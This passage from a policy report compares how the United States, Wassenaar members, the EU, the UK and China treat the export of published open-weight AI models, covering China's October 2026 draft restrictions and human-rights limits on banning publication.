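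A government that wanted to go further would need a ban. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. For weights that are already public, a ban would consist of several measures with different legal bases. BIS could order hosts to stop serving downloads abroad. The government would need another legal power, most likely a new statute, to stop downloads between Americans or to limit services or possession. Each extra measure would cover more of the remaining copies, but would also burden lawful users more and carry a greater risk of losing in court.

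An American ban on released weights could also lead foreign governments and companies to save copies of later models sooner, which would leave even less time for the next rule to work. When the United States cut off Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, foreign customers could do nothing about it. But a foreign ministry or company with a copy of a banned open-weight model could keep using it, and would have good reason to download the next one on the day it appeared.

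## How do other governments treat published technology?

Most countries with dual-use export controls exempt published technology, much as the EAR do. The exemption usually comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use items. China is not a member, but in October 2026 it proposed to exempt AI technology that is already public. The proposal would also require Chinese developers to get a licence before posting the weights of their most advanced models, although the government says it would grant the licence automatically.

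### The Wassenaar notes

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 as a successor to the West's Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. Its members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and nearly every EU country, agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license.

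Two notes to the dual-use list exempt published material. The General Technology Note controls technology needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, but exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information required for a patent application. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, reproduces this note in its guide to export controls. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain and most software that shops sell to anyone and that customers can install without much help.

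Wassenaar defines "in the public domain" as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The EAR's definition of "published" uses nearly the same words, but there are three differences:

- The EAR also require that the material be available to the public, and give examples such as websites and libraries. Wassenaar gives no examples.
- Wassenaar's definition states that copyright restrictions do not matter. BIS said so only in its 2016 explanation.
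- Wassenaar's exemption for public-domain software has no exception for encryption. The United States added its own.

Weights released under an MIT licence easily meet the Wassenaar definition of "in the public domain". If a licence forbids redistribution, it is unclear whether the weights qualify, as it is under the EAR, because the definition makes an exception for copyright restrictions but not for contractual ones.

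The notes rarely matter for a general-purpose model, because nobody needs its weights to make or use a listed item, so the weights are not on the list even while they are private. Most Wassenaar members also have no equivalent of EAR99, the American category for unlisted items that are still subject to the rules. They generally do not restrict unlisted items unless the exporter knows, or officials warn, that the buyer intends a dangerous use.

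### The European Union

Regulation 2021/821 applies in every EU country without national legislation. Its Annex I combines the Wassenaar dual-use list with those of other international groups, and includes both notes and the definition. The exemption is long-standing. An older list on EU Monitor, a website about EU law, already had both notes, and its software note overrode every software entry. A version from IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, exempts public-domain information even from the controls on nuclear technology.

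The regulation defines "export" to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. A developer in Paris that posted listed weights would therefore be exporting them unless the exemption applied from the moment of posting. The EAR needed a special definition to count posting encryption software online as an export.

A Dutch dispute over bird flu research is the best evidence on whether a first publication qualifies for the public-domain exemption. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center made an H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence, and *Science* published the paper in 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement, but in 2013 a Dutch court sided with the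 government, reading the exemptions for public-domain information and basic research narrowly. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question remains open.

The government's position resembled the State Department's reading of the ITAR's public-domain exclusion. The facts were unusually favourable to the government because the virus, unlike a language model's weights, was on the control list.

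Article 4 of the regulation can also cover unlisted items, for example if officials tell an exporter that an item may be for chemical weapons. The public-domain exemption is in the notes to the list, so on a literal reading it does not limit Article 4. But Article 4 is about what a recipient may do with an item, and a developer with a public download page has no particular recipient.

The EU list had no entry for general-purpose model weights at the end of 2025, and no one appears to have formally proposed one. The EU could add one without Wassenaar's agreement, as it did in 2025 for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment after certain Wassenaar members had blocked a consensus.

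The EU regulates open models mainly through its AI Act, which governs what companies put on the European market. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in BIS's former entry 4E091. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks even if they publish the weights. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could stop the developer from offering the weights.

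### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses a list based on the EU's previous regulation, 428/2009 (*UK export control list 2025*, 2025), while the current EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland (*UK export control list 2025*, December edition). Both contain the public-domain exemption. At the end of 2025, neither the UK nor the EU listed general-purpose weights, and there was apparently no formal proposal to add them.

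British law protects publication more explicitly than ECRA does. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use a control order to regulate "the making of information generally available to the public", or the sharing of information that is already available, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to. This protection covers both first posting (Act 1) and later copying (Act 3) if weights count as information.

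The protection is not absolute, because the minister who makes the order decides whether interfering with publication is necessary, and Parliament could repeal the section. But a minister who wanted to require licences for open weights would have to justify interfering with publication specifically, which ECRA does not require BIS to do.

### China's two systems

The Export Control Law of 2020, one of China's two sets of rules on technology exports, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technical data. It has no general exemption for published technology, so any exemption has to come from the rules for a particular item.

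Chinese export control law can cover files as well as goods. In October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry (2025) required licences for technology used to mine and process rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The технology covered included design drawings, process parameters and simulation data. According to CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026), the ministry suspended the measure a month later, after trade talks with the United States, until 10 November 2026.

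The other system, based on the Foreign Trade Law, is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 revision was the fourth, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. An earlier revision, in August 2020, restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the app's algorithm.

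### The October 2026 draft

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a Chinese crackdown on open models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the releases continued. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, cites a Reuters report that the options went as far as barring public release.

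On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. Their announcement, reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

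The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to the journalist Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly its weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

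Rong applies these conditions to existing models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but the restriction does not cover their open versions because these are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit, and the restriction covers it because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It is not covered either, because DeepSeek has posted the full weights under the MIT licence.

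Future releases would come under different rules. China's Commerce Ministry said in a Q&A printed in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, with approval practically on filing. It said that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but offering the model through an API would not. This is a narrower view of exports than the US Commerce Department took in its June order against Anthropic.

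The Chinese draft would treat posting weights as an export that needs a licence, which the ministry would grant automatically. The EAR do not currently require a licence for this. If Chinese officials later wanted to stop a release, they could make the licence discretionary without changing the exemption for technology that is already public.

| | United States (EAR) | EU and UK | China's draft |
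|---|---|---|---|
| Are any general-purpose weights listed? | Not since November 2026 | Not at the end of 2025 | Yes, above the thresholds |
| Would posting listed weights need a licence? | Probably not, on the current text | Unsettled | Yes, but an automatic one |
| Are weights that are already public exempt? | Yes | Yes, from the list | Yes |

A temporary registration system took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, companies must register before they export a listed technology. The announcement does not name open-sourcing among the cases that require registration, but it includes licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and an open licence gives everyone permission to use the technology, including people abroad.

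DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says both then completed open-source releases and licensed their technology abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) says the companies "obtained" the rights to do so, which makes registration sound more like permission. Neither company immediately replied to questions. If the post is accurate, registration has not delayed releases so far.

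### Is China closing its models?

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke's 2026 Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. Her reading fits the draft better, because the ministries created a power to license first posting and promised not to use it to refuse ordinary releases.

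China has practical reasons to keep that promise. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. In August they expected Beijing to settle on three tiers: free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. The October draft is less strict. It includes a ban for the top tier but gives most frontier models an automatic licence instead of a review.

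### Limits without a First Amendment

The main global rule on free expression is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers", through any media. Governments may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals.

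The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained this test in 2011. A law must be precise enough for people to follow and must not give officials unlimited discretion, and the government must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. A licence requirement based on published tests of a model's hacking ability might meet these conditions, but a power to refuse any release that officials thought unwise probably would not.

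The wording of Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights suits developers better than American case law does, because it covers "information" of all kinds, whether or not it expresses a message. But the article is hard to enforce. The UN Human Rights Committee cannot strike down a law, and China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not overturn laws on that ground.

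European developers have a stronger remedy because the European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments on a similar right, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2013 the court accepted that Article 10 covered running The Pirate Bay, because the site let other people share information, but it rejected the complaint of two men convicted over the site because Sweden had good reason to enforce copyright. A European host of open weights might therefore be able to establish that its activity is protected expression, a threshold question that troubles American courts, and then argue about whether the restriction is necessary.

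The European Court of Human Rights has also given weight to whether information is already public. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), injunctions had barred British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The court accepted the injunctions up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards. In *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995), police had seized a magazine issue containing a secret service report. The publishers printed about 2,500 more copies and sold them on the streets of Amsterdam. The court held that the later order withdrawing the issue from circulation was unnecessary because so many people had already seen the report.

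Both governments were trying to protect secrets, as the DVD association was in *Bunner*. A government that instead wanted to reduce how many people can use a dangerous model could argue that removing each copy still helps.

### One country's control, another country's copy

If BIS brought an American model's published weights back under the EAR and a German company kept offering the file to users in Brazil, the United States would regard each download as a reexport. Under the EU list, the weights would be in the public domain, so the German company would need no EU licence. A German official could ask whether the new American rule is a "restriction" on dissemination, but a foreign rule that does not bind the host in Germany is unlikely to count.

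The United States could still put the company on the Entity List, but it would have trouble prosecuting the managers, because extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries.

China has the same problem with its older models. A Chinese official said the country's open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That figure overstates the number of people with copies, since one user or automated system can download a file many times. Even so, Beijing could not recover the copies, and its draft has no provision for doing so.

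Other countries' exemptions for published technology make no difference until a model's weights are first posted. If Beijing refused to let Moonshot post its next model, nobody in Germany or the United States would have a copy for those exemptions to cover. The country where the developer keeps the weights can therefore control their release on its own, but it cannot stop a developer elsewhere from posting a similar model.

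Wassenaar would be a poor forum for closing that gap because any member, including Russia, can block a new entry or a change to the notes, and the result would not bind China. An agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the leading developers, and both governments have already used 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as a threshold. But BIS's rule exempted published weights of any size, while China's draft would require a licence to publish them.
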